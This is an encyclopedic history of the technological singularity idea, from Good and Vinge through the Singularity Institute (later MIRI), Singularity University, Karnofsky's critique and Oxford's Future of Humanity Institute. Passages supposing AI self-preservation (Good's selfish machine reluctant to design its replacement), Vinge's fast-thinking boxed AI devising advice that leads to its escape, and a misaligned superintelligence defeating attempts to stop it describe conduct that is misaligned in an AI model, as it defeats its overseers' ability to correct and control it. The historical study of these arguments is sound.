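# The technological singularity: its origins, the institutes that studied it in the 2010s, and the dispute over an intelligence explosion

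## Where the idea came from and the three things it means

The technological singularity is a predicted break in human history that would follow the creation of machines more intelligent than people. The usual argument is that people design machines, so a machine better than people at every kind of intellectual work would also be better at designing machines. Each generation of machines would then design a better one, eventually leaving human ability far behind. Mathematicians put the idea forward in talks and papers in the 1950s and 1960s. It entered science fiction in the 1980s, and by the 2010s several institutes were working on it or on the dangers their founders saw in it.

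The word "singularity" refers to at least three claims: that machines will improve machines in a runaway process, that nobody can foresee events once smarter-than-human minds exist, and that technical progress as a whole follows an accelerating curve. A person can accept any one of them and reject the other two. Different people introduced them in writing at different times.

### A remark of von Neumann's

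The oldest text that writers on the singularity usually cite is *John von Neumann* (Ulam, 1958), a long memoir that Stanislaw Ulam wrote for the American Mathematical Society after his friend's death in February 1957. Von Neumann was a mathematician who had turned late in life to computing and the theory of automata. Ulam recalled a conversation with him about the ever faster progress of technology and the changes it was making to how people live, which both seemed to be heading toward "some essential singularity in the history of the race," past which human affairs could not continue in their familiar form.

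In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function stops behaving regularly, as 1/x does at zero. At an essential singularity, the function has no limit, not even infinity. For example, e^(1/z), where z is a complex number, comes arbitrarily close to every possible value in any region around zero, however small. It is not known whether von Neumann had the technical meaning in mind.

Ulam's account is a thin source because he paraphrased von Neumann, gave no date for the conversation, and reported no argument. When he sent a draft to Robert Oppenheimer, the director of the Institute for Advanced Study, Ulam (1957) mentioned that he had written it in haste to meet a deadline. The sentence about the singularity comes straight after one in which von Neumann worries that humanity may lose its curiosity about science. It describes acceleration towards some kind of limit, but doesn't mention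 thinking machines.

### Good's ultraintelligent machine

The runaway argument comes from Irving John Good, a British statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on codebreaking during the war. He published it three times between 1959 and 1965, with different details each time.

Good gave the earliest version at the end of a lecture at IBM in December 1958 on perceptrons, the simple artificial neural networks that the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt was then developing. In *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, Good (1959) wrote that once engineers spend perhaps $100 million to build a machine good enough to design a better one, an "explosion" will follow. Machines will take over all the problems of science and technology, and people will no longer have to work. Good thought that whether this led to utopia or the extermination of the human race would depend on how the machines handled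 it, so the important thing would be to give them the aim of serving human beings.

Good also thought that a mechanical brain would probably not be of much use until it came near a "critical size." In that case, very little time would separate a world with no very good machine from a world with a great many. He therefore favored work on ordinary general-purpose computers, which he expected to lengthen the transition and give people a chance to adapt. He guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take twenty years, multiplied or divided by one and a half, which gives a range of about 1972 to 1989, counting from the lecture.

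Three years later, in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, a chapter in a 1962 book of scientific speculations, Good tried to explain why the final steps toward a highly intelligent machine would add little to its cost. He pointed out that evolution took billions of years to produce a human baby, and that human forms account for only about a million of those years. He concluded that the main problem is to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine with a baby's latent intelligence would cost many times more than the lizard, but a baby Newton, or something better, would need only "a further small percentage increase in cost." People could then educate the machine, teach it how it was made, and ask it to design one both larger and far more economical. Good expected an "explosive" development in science to follow, far faster than any in the history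 of science. He now guessed that the date would be 1978.

Of the three, the 1962 chapter contains the most candid discussion of what might go wrong with the argument. A selfish machine might not want to design its own replacement, so Good suggested letting it improve itself instead, for example by growing larger. Machine intelligence might also have a ceiling, in which case people would have to settle for machines that were merely "fantastically useful" for finding information. In a note, he wondered whether a brain with too many neurons would become impossible to organize, as businesses and countries can be too large. He still thought there was probably no ceiling. One of the book's editors added a comment in brackets that some scientific problems might be so intractable that even a very good artificial intelligence would need a very long time to make progress on them. Economists later used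 data to make much the same objection.

The most quoted version of the idea is Good's 1965 paper *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, which opens by claiming that human survival depends on building such a machine soon. Good defined it as a machine that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man ..." Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines, and "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'" that would leave human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would therefore be "the last invention that man need ever make," provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control." This condition is strange because it relies on the machine to supply the method for controlling it. Good did not pursue the point, except to complain that people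 seldom raised it outside science fiction.

The explosion can happen only if the step from human-level intelligence to something well above it is affordable. Good addressed this in reply to B. V. Bowden, who had said on British television in August 1962 that nobody had any reason to build a machine as intelligent as a man, because it is easier to make human brains in the usual way. Good conceded that a machine of ordinary intellect would not be worth the money. But if engineers could build one at all, he thought it "fairly probable" that twice the money would buy ultraintelligence. He gave no calculation for that figure. The closest he came was the lizard argument of 1962, which assumes that the time evolution took over a stage is a fair guide to what engineers will pay for it. If ultraintelligence cost a thousand times as much as a machine of ordinary intellect, rather than twice as much,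 the explosion might still happen, but much later and more slowly.

Good then estimated the machine's worth. Another writer had put the value to the world of the economist John Maynard Keynes at £100 billion or more. Good suggested that an ultraintelligent machine might be worth a million times that, which he called a "megakeynes." He added that "the sign is uncertain," because the machine might give humanity a good chance of surviving indefinitely or might make humanity redundant. He doubted that anyone would spend more than a thousandth of a keynes, about £100 million, before seeing the machine work. On those figures, the spending would be a billionth of the machine's potential value, so even a minute chance of success would justify it. Later writers on the subject often made similar arguments, in which enormous stakes outweigh tiny probabilities.

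Good's paper was more accurate about the engineering than about the dates. He expected a very large artificial neural network working massively in parallel, perhaps with miniature radio transmitters linking its elements, and an ordinary computer alongside for the more formal operations. It would learn from experience through positive and negative reinforcement, and teaching it would resemble teaching a child. It would also have to handle ordinary language with great ease, so that its instructor could teach it quickly and it could later teach the instructor. Apart from the radio links, this is a fair description of the AI systems of the 2020s, which are huge neural networks that work in ordinary language and whose training includes reinforcement.

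Later writers replaced most of Good's vocabulary. *Superintelligence* is now the usual word for an intellect far above the human level in nearly all fields. *Recursive self-improvement* is a process in which an AI system improves AI systems and the improved systems make the next improvement. The term covers both a machine that designs a successor and one that enlarges itself. An *intelligence explosion* is recursive self-improvement that speeds up until machines are far beyond the human level. Self-improvement could happen without an explosion if each round were harder than the last and the process slowed to a stop. *Takeoff* is the passage from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence. Writers call it fast if it takes days to months, and slow if it takes years or decades. Good's "critical size" was an early argument for a fast takeoff, and someone who rejects it can still accept the rest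 of what he wrote.

### Vinge and the limit on prediction

Good used the word "explosion," but the name "technological singularity" came from Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University who also wrote science fiction. In a 2001 interview quoted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction under *Singularity*, Vinge recalled first using the term on a panel in 1982. He wrote a short column about it for the magazine *Omni* in January 1983, and in *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography* he lists the column as his first attempt at the subject in print.

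In the column, Vinge wrote that once people create intelligences greater than their own, history will reach a point that nobody can see past, which he compared to the "knotted space-time" inside a black hole. He was partly complaining as a novelist, because writers could no longer extrapolate realistically to an interstellar future. Anyone who wanted to set a story more than a century ahead had to put a nuclear war in between, to hold progress back enough for the world to stay intelligible. In the 2001 interview, Vinge distinguished his idea from von Neumann's remark. Both men thought the future would become unknowable, but von Neumann was talking about technical progress in general, while Vinge thought the cause would be technology making something smarter than a human being.

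Ten years later, Vinge (1993) set the idea out at length in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, written for a NASA-sponsored symposium. He predicted that within thirty years people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence, and that the human era would end shortly afterward. Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for the previous thirty years, so Vinge gave dates and said he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030.

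There were four ways in which it might come about:

- Computers might become awake and superhumanly intelligent.
- Large computer networks might "wake up," together with the people using them.
- The connection between person and computer might grow so intimate that the user would count as superhuman.
- Biologists might find ways to improve the human intellect.

All the routes except the biological one depend heavily on better computer hardware, and Vinge based his dates largely on its steady improvement over the preceding decades. He called the routes through networks and interfaces intelligence amplification, and thought them very probably easier than pure AI because they start from minds that already work. A person with a doctorate and a good workstation, he reckoned, could already get top marks on any written intelligence test. He proposed chess tournaments for teams of humans and computers,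 and more research on connecting nerves to silicon. He had also hoped that amplification would be safer, but admitted that he could not show it. He worried that individuals with amplified minds might form a "rather sinister elite," and thought that evolution had bred into people a deadliness that they bring to any competition.

Vinge expected rapid change because of an analogy with evolution. Animals adapt to problems, but often no faster than natural selection, which has to test everything in the real world. Humans can run "what if" experiments in their heads, which lets them solve many problems thousands of times faster. He thought minds that ran such simulations even faster would be as far from humans as humans are from the lower animals. He imagined the decisive changes arriving within a month or two of the first breakthrough, or even a day or two. The analogy makes a large jump conceivable,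 but it doesn't show how long the jump would take. Although human thought was faster than natural selection, people still took many thousands of years to get from stone tools to computers.

In his 1993 paper, Vinge described the limit on prediction as "an opaque wall across the future" that science-fiction writers were the first to run into. He put the claim more strongly at some times than at others. In a 1995 *Wired* interview, which Elon University keeps in a collection of early predictions about the internet, he called things beyond that point "completely unknowable." Yet the 1993 paper ends with several pages on what life might be like there for minds that can merge, copy parts of themselves and communicate far faster than speech.

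Much of that discussion rests on a distinction between two kinds of superhuman mind. *Weak superhumanity* is a mind of human quality that runs very fast. Vinge used it to argue against confining a superintelligence, because a prisoner who thought a million times faster than the jailers would have years of subjective time to devise helpful advice that would also lead to its escape. *Strong superhumanity* is a mind of better quality, which he admitted is hard to describe precisely. As an illustration, he thought it doubtful that a dog's mind, run at enormous speed for a thousand years of dog time, would reach a single human insight. He thought most speculation of the day assumed the weak kind, though the strong kind was the better guide to a world after the singularity. A fast human mind would be alarming but still comprehensible, so the argument that people cannot predict what lies beyond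 the singularity depends on strong superhumanity.

Vinge also described, more plainly than most later enthusiasts, what people should expect to see if no singularity was coming. It might never come because machines cannot think, as the philosopher John Searle and the physicist Roger Penrose argued, or because brains are much more powerful than they look. At a 1992 workshop held by the computer maker Thinking Machines, a minority of participants put the largest computers of the day within a factor of a thousand of the human brain. Another minority suspected that single neurons do far more computing than people assumed, which could leave the machines short by a factor of ten billion. If no singularity was coming, Vinge wrote, hardware performance would begin to level off in the early 2000s because engineers would be unable to automate the increasingly complex work of designing new chips. There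 would be very powerful hardware and excellent signal processing, but nothing would ever "wake up." People would probably remember the period as a golden age, and it would also be the end of progress.

Most participants at that workshop sided with the roboticist Hans Moravec, who compared the computing power of brains and machines and extrapolated the trend to estimate a date. Vinge took the hardware trend from Moravec's book *Mind Children* (1988), along with the estimate that computers would match the brain's raw power in ten to forty years. Vinge noted that matching the hardware does not provide the software. He expected the programming to involve many false starts, and true machine intelligence to arrive only once hardware was well past the human level.

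Through the 1990s these arguments took place mainly on the Extropians email list, whose members hoped that technology would overcome aging, scarcity and the limits of the human mind. In 1998 the economist Robin Hanson tried to organize a proper critical examination of Vinge's idea there. Hanson records in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* that he invited thirty-four people to comment, including Good, Moravec and the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky. Thirteen did, Vinge replied, and two weeks of open debate on the list followed in September.

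When questioned, Vinge reduced his idea to two claims: that superhuman intelligence is a plausible outcome if technical progress continues, and that the progress after it would be qualitatively harder to understand than past advances. He said he liked to speculate about what lay beyond, usually after acknowledging that he had no business doing so. This exasperated his host, Hanson (1998), who complained in *Singularity: Vinge responds* that the concept now amounted to "big changes will come when we get superhumans," and that Vinge's dramatic opinions about dates and speed were no part of it and went undefended. In another message to the list, *Singularity - Clarifying Timing Claims*, Hanson argued that the real disagreement was over timing. Most people will grant that almost anything might happen in a billion years, but Vinge thought changes on that scale were likely within a few years of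 the first superhuman machine, and he supported this mostly by analogy with the past. Hanson's complaint seems fair, since the 1993 paper had offered only an analogy on the question of speed. The later dispute over takeoff is largely an attempt to find a better argument.

### Three schools

By the 2000s people were using "singularity" for all of this. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had taken part in the 1998 debate and later became one of the best-known writers on the dangers of AI, tried to separate the meanings in a 2007 essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's blog. He found three schools, each with a modest core claim and a much bolder strong claim. In his view, the core claims support one another, but the strong claims tend to contradict one another.

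**The intelligence explosion** is Good's idea and the version Yudkowsky himself holds. It claims that intelligence produces technology, so technology that improves intelligence creates a feedback loop. In the strong claim, Yudkowsky compares this loop to nuclear fission, with each improvement triggering on average more than one further improvement of similar size. If every improvement leads to k others, a single one leads to 1 + k + k² + … improvements in total, counting itself. The sum is 2 when k is 0.5 and 10 when k is 0.9, and in both cases the process dies out. When k is 1 or more, the sum has no limit, and only physics stops the growth. Progress need not have been speeding up beforehand. If Good was right about a critical size, k might stay below 1 for decades while research moved slowly, then rise above 1 within months, and extrapolating the earlier trend would have given no warning.

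**The event horizon** is Yudkowsky's name for Vinge's idea that there is a limit on prediction. Its core claim is that minds above the human level will make the future different in kind, and stranger than most science fiction. The strong claim is that such a future is absolutely unpredictable, because you would have to be as smart as those minds to know what they would do. For example, you would have to play chess as well as the computer Deep Blue to know where it will move. This reasoning doesn't extend to the result of the game, since a weak player can still predict with some confidence who will win. The limit on prediction can also exist without runaway improvement. If a brain implant made its users much cleverer than anyone alive today, but even they couldn't improve on it, their society might baffle us although intelligence had risen only once. In their strong forms, the ideas of an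 event horizon and a runaway contradict each other, because predicting that superintelligence will climb quickly to the limits of physics requires predicting what supposedly unpredictable minds will do.

**Accelerating change** is the claim closest to the remark Ulam reported, and its best-known advocate is the inventor Ray Kurzweil. The core claim is that new technology speeds up further technological change, so change is faster now than 500 years ago and was faster then than 5,000 years ago, while people intuitively expect the old pace to continue. The strong claim is that change follows smooth curves, usually exponential ones, so a careful forecaster can predict when particular inventions, including AI, will arrive. Yudkowsky used an example to show how this conflicts with the other strong claims. In it, a forecaster extends Moore's Law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors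 on a chip, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI and uses it to describe the year 2099. This contradicts the strong event horizon claim, which holds that nobody can know what happens after superhuman minds appear. It also contradicts the strong intelligence explosion claim, because faster minds would be doing the research by then and the old curve, which human engineers produced, would no longer hold.

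Yudkowsky credited Vinge with coining the word and took the event horizon to be its original meaning. That is right for the technological singularity as a named idea, though Ulam had used "singularity" in print twenty-five years before the *Omni* column. Few of the people Yudkowsky sorted fit neatly into one school. Vinge took his dates from a hardware curve and his mechanism from Good, whose forecast of an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century he quoted in 1993. He added the opaque wall himself, so his short paper contains all three ideas. Kurzweil also mixes them. According to an archived 2014 copy of Wikipedia's article *Technological singularity*, he reserves the word for a rapid rise in intelligence, as opposed to other technologies, and expects machine intelligence to exceed the sum of human brainpower by a wide margin in 2045.

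## The Singularity Institute and Singularity University

Two organizations in the San Francisco Bay Area had "singularity" in their names but drew opposite conclusions from the idea. The Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence was founded in 2000 to speed up the creation of superhuman AI. Within a few years, its staff believed that such an AI would probably wipe out humanity unless somebody first worked out how to give it the right goals. Singularity University opened in 2009 to teach executives and entrepreneurs how to use fast-improving technology. In Yudkowsky's scheme, the Institute belonged to the intelligence explosion school and the University to the accelerating change school.

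### An institute that reversed its purpose

Yudkowsky was twenty when he founded the Institute in July 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins, who funded it. According to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, the Institute told the tax authorities that its purpose was to "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence." *Friendly* was Yudkowsky's term for an AI whose goals fit reasonably well with what people want. In 2001 the Institute started work on Flare, a programming language for writing such an AI, but abandoned it in 2003.

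During those years Yudkowsky realized that a superintelligence would not necessarily follow human morality. By 2005, when the Institute moved from Atlanta to the Bay Area, its main subject had become the dangers of AI, which few scientists in the field paid attention to at the time. The Institute still wanted to build a superintelligence, and in 2008 it backed OpenCog, a project to create artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that can do every kind of intellectual work. Yudkowsky expected a fast takeoff, which would leave no time to correct a machine with the wrong goals, so he wanted the first one to be Friendly.

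The Institute relied on small donations and a few rich backers. Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal, matched gifts of up to $100,000 in the winter of 2005–06 and then joined its board of advisors. Five years later Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, and another donor, Edwin Evans, matched up to $125,000. The Institute's budget for 2009 was $541,080. In November of that year an intern discovered that a former contractor had stolen $118,803, equal to more than a fifth of the budget.

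Most outsiders knew the Institute through the Singularity Summit, a conference that Yudkowsky, Kurzweil and Thiel started at Stanford University in May 2006. The Institute held it every year until October 2012, in the Bay Area or New York. Speakers at the first Summit included the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter and the environmental writer Bill McKibben. The 2010 program included Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, who founded the AI company DeepMind that year, and the Institute's last Summit included Vinge and the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Steven Pinker. Joshua Fox, who had followed the Institute since 2005, wrote in *The Singularity Wars* that the Summit was its main publicity tool because well-known speakers lent it some of their standing. Most of them talked about whatever interested them, and only the occasional speaker from the Institute discussed an intelligence explosion.

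The Institute also reached the public through writing that seemed to have even less to do with AI. Yudkowsky wrote a long series of essays on how to reason well, first on Hanson's blog Overcoming Bias and then on LessWrong, a community site he launched in February 2009. He and Hanson also debated the intelligence explosion on Overcoming Bias in late 2008. In 2010 Yudkowsky began publishing a novel about a rationalist Harry Potter. At least four of the Institute's major donors in 2013 later said that the novel was their first contact with it. The rationale was that essays about AI had not attracted enough people who could think sensibly about the future, so the Institute would train people to think and then bring them back to AI. Fox judged that this worked very well for recruitment but distracted the Institute from the problem it existed to solve.

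### A university for executives

Singularity University came out of a dinner. According to the university's *Who founded SU*, Peter Diamandis, the entrepreneur behind the X Prize competitions, had read Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* and proposed a school for leaders who could not keep up with the exponential pace of technology. Kurzweil announced the school at the TED conference in February 2009 and became its chancellor.

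Singularity University rented space at NASA's Ames Research Center in Silicon Valley. According to a press release from NASA (2009), the school offered a nine-week summer course for graduates, a ten-day course for managers and a three-day course for chief executives. The release listed the director of Ames among the founders. NASA later clarified that he had only hosted the founding conference and that no NASA employee had a financial interest in the school.

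According to Digital Trends, the summer students were to spend three weeks covering ten fields, from biotechnology to finance, then three weeks on one of those fields and three on a project. They would leave with a certificate. Google gave the school $1 million. Tuition was $25,000, and Scientific American's *Singularity University* put the first class at about forty students, who would have brought in another $1 million if they all paid in full. The school could thus collect more than three times as much in one summer as the Institute had budgeted for the year.

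The summer course covered poverty, health and other "grand challenges," according to Diamandis in HuffPost's *Founding of the Singularity University* (2009). Companies soon became a large part of the business. By 2013 the University was running a start-up incubator in which Coca-Cola was considering its own laboratory, and managers hoped for ten corporate partners that year, according to Fortune's *A different kind of incubator* (2013). Companies were interested in bright young people, possible joint ventures and good publicity. The University was never accredited and granted no degrees.

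Yudkowsky called the University's work "technoyay." Fox thought it had little to do with the singularity even in Kurzweil's sense, since Kurzweil wrote about a transformation of human life around the 2040s, while the University taught people about the next generation of gadgets. One reader objected that anyone who believes in accelerating change will naturally want to help people contribute to it. That seems right, because if progress follows a smooth curve, it makes sense to study the curve and prepare for the next stretch, though that approach is of little use to someone who expects a sudden explosion.

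Kurzweil was nominally on the Institute's board for part of the period up to 2010. A commenter who had looked through the minutes reported that for most of that time Kurzweil didn't know he was on the board, because of a misunderstanding.

### Karnofsky's critique

The most thorough review of the Singularity Institute came from GiveWell, which recommends charities to donors based on evidence that they do good. GiveWell's readers kept asking about the Institute. In a 2010 blog post, GiveWell took the risks of AI seriously and regretted that many people laughed them off, but did not think the Institute was a good place to give. In May 2012, GiveWell co-founder Holden Karnofsky published the full case for this view on LessWrong, where the Institute's supporters would read it.

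Karnofsky had three objections to the Institute's reasoning. The first was that a Friendly AI would be extraordinarily dangerous. He put the chance of catastrophe above 90% if anyone switched the machine on, even if the Institute had a proof that its design was safe and a hundred of the world's most capable people had checked it. The proof might contain a mistake, the formal definition of safety might leave something out, or the machine might have a flawed picture of the world that showed only after it had begun to change things. He argued that complicated plans usually fail when nobody can test and correct them along the way.

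Karnofsky's second objection was that the Institute had overlooked a safer kind of machine, which he called a *tool* as opposed to an *agent*. His example was Google Maps, which scores the possible routes and displays the best one, then leaves the user to decide whether to take it. Both kinds of software first calculate which action would best achieve a goal. A tool then reports the result to a person, whereas an agent carries out the action. Karnofsky expected AGI to arrive as a tool because programmers can nearly always separate the calculation from the action, and people could then use that tool to work out how to build a safe agent. He argued that the Institute was encouraging the more dangerous design by concentrating on Friendly agents.

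Third, Karnofsky thought the Institute's scenario was far too specific. It depended on a sudden jump to AGI from a world much like that of 2012, but he thought specialized programs might well change the world beyond recognition before then. He compared part of the Institute's work to "trying to design Facebook before the Internet was in use," and saw a more than 90% chance that its distinction between Friendly and unfriendly goals would turn out to be irrelevant or meaningless.

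Karnofsky criticized the organization more bluntly. He said it had produced few publications and won few impressive endorsements. Even Thiel and Kurzweil did not seem to share its views, since Thiel wanted faster innovation and Kurzweil thought safety depended on transparency and strong institutions. Karnofsky also said the staff believed they were unusually rational but had no achievements to support that belief. He rejected the argument, much like Good's in 1965, that the stakes were high enough to justify a donation even if the chance of success was tiny, and noted that the Institute's own leaders rejected it too. He advised donors who cared about such risks to put their money in a fund and wait for a better organization.

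Luke Muehlhauser, who had gone from intern to executive director in 2011, conceded most of the points about management. In comments on *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, he recalled that when he first called the Institute's advisors, most told him that nobody there had ever asked for their advice. Many of his reforms came from books on running a nonprofit, and several cost almost nothing. Yudkowsky wrote that he "didn't have the ability to run this organization, and knew this," and that the people he had hoped would run it hadn't been able to either.

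The two men conceded less about AI itself. They agreed that Friendly AI was very hard, but said this was why somebody had to start early. They argued that a tool could also do great harm if people followed a plan they didn't understand, so its builders would need the same expertise. They also argued that agents would be more useful than tools, and that even if six careful teams built only tools, a seventh could still build an agent. Karnofsky had anticipated this reply. He wrote that a programmer reckless enough to unleash an agent for the sake of power was unlikely to apply a theory of Friendliness, and that the remedy was security.

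A systems administrator commented that in everyday work, people soon let a reliable question-answering script act on its answers, because nobody wants to keep approving each action. This considerably weakens Karnofsky's second objection, because if a programmer can easily leave out the step that carries out a plan, the next programmer can easily put it back.

Muehlhauser's reply to the third objection is the most surprising, because he headed the Singularity Institute and yet denied that its mission depended on an intelligence explosion. He argued that machines would eventually do most work because they are easy to copy and modify, and that they would not necessarily do what people like. Even without an explosion, change could come quickly if there was a *hardware overhang*, meaning that a great deal of computing power was already in place when someone found the right software. One such machine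 could then become ten billion as fast as people could copy the program. This position is easier to defend than the one the Institute was known for, although he admitted that nobody there had yet written it up in detail.

### Selling the name

In December 2012 the Institute sold the Summit and the "Singularity" brand to Singularity University, and agreed to change its name so that people would stop confusing the two organizations. On January 30, 2013 it became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI. MIRI said researchers had told it they would feel awkward working somewhere with a narrow or "partisan" name. It had already handed its courses on reasoning to a new organization, the Center for Applied Rationality, and would now do only research.

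That research was mathematical, and a first week-long workshop on logic, probability and self-reference took place in November 2012, before the sale. When Karnofsky came to discuss strategy in October 2013, Yudkowsky's next task was to describe open problems in Friendly AI as quickly as possible, and Muehlhauser and two colleagues handled all the administration, according to the transcript in Open Philanthropy's *Conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013). MIRI called its program Agent Foundations and studied idealized reasoners instead of existing AI systems. One question was how a machine could trust a successor it had designed.

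### Paying for mathematics that few could judge

Karnofsky later led Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that grew out of GiveWell. In 2016 it considered giving MIRI $1.5 million a year for two years, enough to pay for four to six more researchers. MIRI had spent $1.65 million in 2015, about three times the Institute's 2009 budget, and expected to spend up to $2 million in 2016. Its director, Nate Soares, said that with $3–4 million a year it could employ nine core researchers and four to eight in supporting roles.

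Open Philanthropy asked MIRI for its best recent work and received five results. Four concerned *logical uncertainty*, the problem of assigning sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that would take too long to prove. The fifth concerned how a program can reason reliably about programs like itself. Four technical advisors shared the reading, among them Dario Amodei and Christopher Olah, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic. Seven computer science professors and a graduate student wrote outside reviews, and an Open Philanthropy staff member spent about a hundred hours trying to understand why the research program mattered.

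Most of the reviewers found the work technically nontrivial but unimpressive, though they praised one paper on getting a proof-checking program to reason about itself. Open Philanthropy compared the total output to what a bright, unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. The advisors also agreed strongly that the research program was especially unlikely to help if deep learning, the training of large neural networks, led to transformative AI within twenty years. This judgment was damaging because the field went on to pursue deep learning.

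MIRI had predicted that the reviewers would be unimpressed whether or not it had made progress, because they would not have time for enough discussion. If so, the reviews are weak evidence against the work, but donors have little other evidence to judge it by. Paul Christiano, the most favorable of the advisors, had thought about these problems the longest and had also worked with MIRI. His optimism could reflect either deeper understanding or closeness to the project.

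Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 for one year. It wanted to reward MIRI for describing in depth, as early as 2001, the problem of matching a machine's goals to human values, when almost nobody else did. It also valued having a few people in the field who expected standard methods to fail. But it complained that MIRI's undiplomatic communication had made mainstream AI researchers more dismissive of the whole subject. MIRI (2016) called the award its largest grant to date and announced it alongside a $300,000 gift from a private donor, Blake Borgeson.

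A year later Open Philanthropy increased its support to $3.75 million over three years. One of the five results, a method called *logical induction*, had existed only as a presentation at the time of the outside review. After MIRI wrote it up, a leading machine learning researcher reviewed it very favorably. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2017) explains that the staff were still skeptical, given the balance of advice, but now saw a "nontrivial chance" that the research would prove extremely valuable. They also worried less about seeming to endorse MIRI, because they had since made other grants in the field.

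Open Philanthropy aimed to cover about half of MIRI's budget, so its grant of $1.25 million a year implies total spending of around $2.5 million. According to MIRI's *A major grant from the Open Philanthropy Project* (2017), Open Philanthropy might give more if the extra spending looked valuable enough and other donors gave enough to keep its share to half.

Open Philanthropy made MIRI two more grants, $2,652,500 in 2019 and $7,703,750 in 2020, each over two years. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2019) records that a committee's pooled judgment set the size of the first. The 2020 grant came to about $3.85 million a year, roughly twice what MIRI had planned to spend in 2016. By July 2022 Open Philanthropy had given MIRI more than $14.7 million, according to a count on the EA Forum, a discussion site for people who try to do good as effectively as possible. Vitalik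 Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, gave MIRI several million dollars' worth of Ethereum in 2021.

In 2018, MIRI decided to keep most new research private by default, in case it helped someone build dangerous AI. By the time of the two later grants, outsiders could therefore judge less of its work than in 2016.

### What became of them

Singularity University lost its annual grant from Google in the late 2010s and faced allegations of sexual assault, embezzlement and discrimination. Some of the allegations went back to its founding, according to *Singularity Group*. In November 2019 its chief executive left after eight years and it planned to cut staff, according to a Bloomberg report quoted in Slashdot's *Silicon Valley's Singularity University Is Cutting Staff, CEO Exits*. By 2023 it had new managers. As of 2026 it is a company based in Santa Clara that sells executive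 courses and consulting, and it advertises experts in subjects such as biotechnology, AI and "Exponential Thinking."

In 2023 Soares became president of MIRI and Malo Bourgon, a longtime member of staff, became chief executive. MIRI changed course again in January 2024, when Bourgon announced that policy and public communication now took priority over technical research, which would continue. In 2012 the plan had been to build a Friendly AI before anyone else built an unfriendly one. By 2024 MIRI had concluded that AI development would lead to human extinction by default. It called for an international agreement to halt progress toward smarter-than-human AI until people understood such systems far better and could secure them against misuse, and it set up a team to study how governments could enforce a halt.

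Yudkowsky and Soares took the case to the general public in September 2025 with a book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They mean the title literally, provided the builders use anything like present methods. Companies train their AI systems instead of writing them line by line, and Yudkowsky and Soares argue that companies therefore cannot reliably choose the goals a system ends up with. In their view, a superintelligence with even slightly wrong goals would have no reason to keep people alive and could defeat any attempt to stop it. Karnofsky had warned in 2012 that switching on such a machine would probably end in disaster even if its makers had a proof of its safety, and the book describes companies racing to build one without any proof.

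## The university centres and the Future of Life Institute

Neither of those organizations belonged to an established university. The subject reached Oxford, Cambridge and Berkeley under another name, *existential risk*. Nick Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher, had defined this in a 2002 paper as the risk of an outcome that would wipe out intelligent life from Earth or permanently and drastically reduce its potential. A superintelligence with the wrong goals is one of several such risks, as is an engineered plague. The new name made the subject easier for academics to take up, because a biologist or an astronomer could work on existential risk without believing that a singularity was coming.

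### Oxford's three-year project

Bostrom had been a member of the Extropians list in the 1990s and had a postdoctoral position at Oxford by 2003. In 2005 James Martin, a computing entrepreneur who had written more than a hundred books, gave the university over £70 million, its largest gift up to then. A small part of the money paid for the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), which Bostrom opened that November with funding for three years. The journalist Tom Ough (2025) reports in *The Anti-Catastrophe League* that, according to FHI legend, Bostrom won Martin over at a university dinner, though Bostrom remembers no single turning point.

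Anders Sandberg, a neuroscientist whom Bostrom hired in the first months, stayed until the end and wrote the institute's final report, *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (2024), which he warns is neither unbiased nor complete. According to the report, Bostrom had only three salaried researchers in the early years. They sometimes worked on less relevant topics to pay the bills, but still published forty journal papers in less than two years. Their first big project was an EU-funded study of the ethics of human enhancement. In 2006 FHI started Overcoming Bias, the blog on which Hanson and Yudkowsky later debated the intelligence explosion, and in 2008 Yudkowsky spoke at FHI's conference on global catastrophes.

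Two of FHI's early reports dealt with routes to superhuman intelligence. The first came out of a May 2007 workshop on *whole brain emulation*, which means copying a particular brain into software in enough detail that the copy works as the original did. In *Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap* (2008), Sandberg and Bostrom divided the job into three parts: scanning the brain, turning the scans into a model, and running the model. The computing power required depends on how detailed the model must be, which nobody knew. Emulation mattered to people who expected a singularity because it might produce a machine with human abilities before anyone understood how intelligence works. Some of the original participants reviewed the field at a second workshop in Oxford in 2023. Sandberg thinks that many of the "blue-sky visions" of 2007 had become practical by then.

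The other report, *Machine Intelligence Survey* (2011), gave the results of a questionnaire about when machines might reach human-level intelligence. FHI surveyed experts several more times. Sandberg says that the experts hardly agreed on anything and that there is good reason to doubt their forecasts, but he thinks it is still useful to know what people in the field believe.

FHI's staff did not have to teach, and most of their meetings were about ideas. Bostrom hired people on contracts of two or three years because Oxford made it nearly impossible to fire anyone. FHI offered an extension to only about 30% of them. By the late 2010s it had about forty staff. Its largest team, under the political scientist Allan Dafoe, studied how governments and companies should manage AI.

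### *Superintelligence* and its readers

Bostrom began a book on existential risk in 2009, but the chapter on AI grew into a separate book, *Superintelligence*, which came out in 2014 and made the *New York Times* bestseller list. It brought the arguments for an intelligence explosion, and for the danger of one, to people who had never heard of the Singularity Institute.

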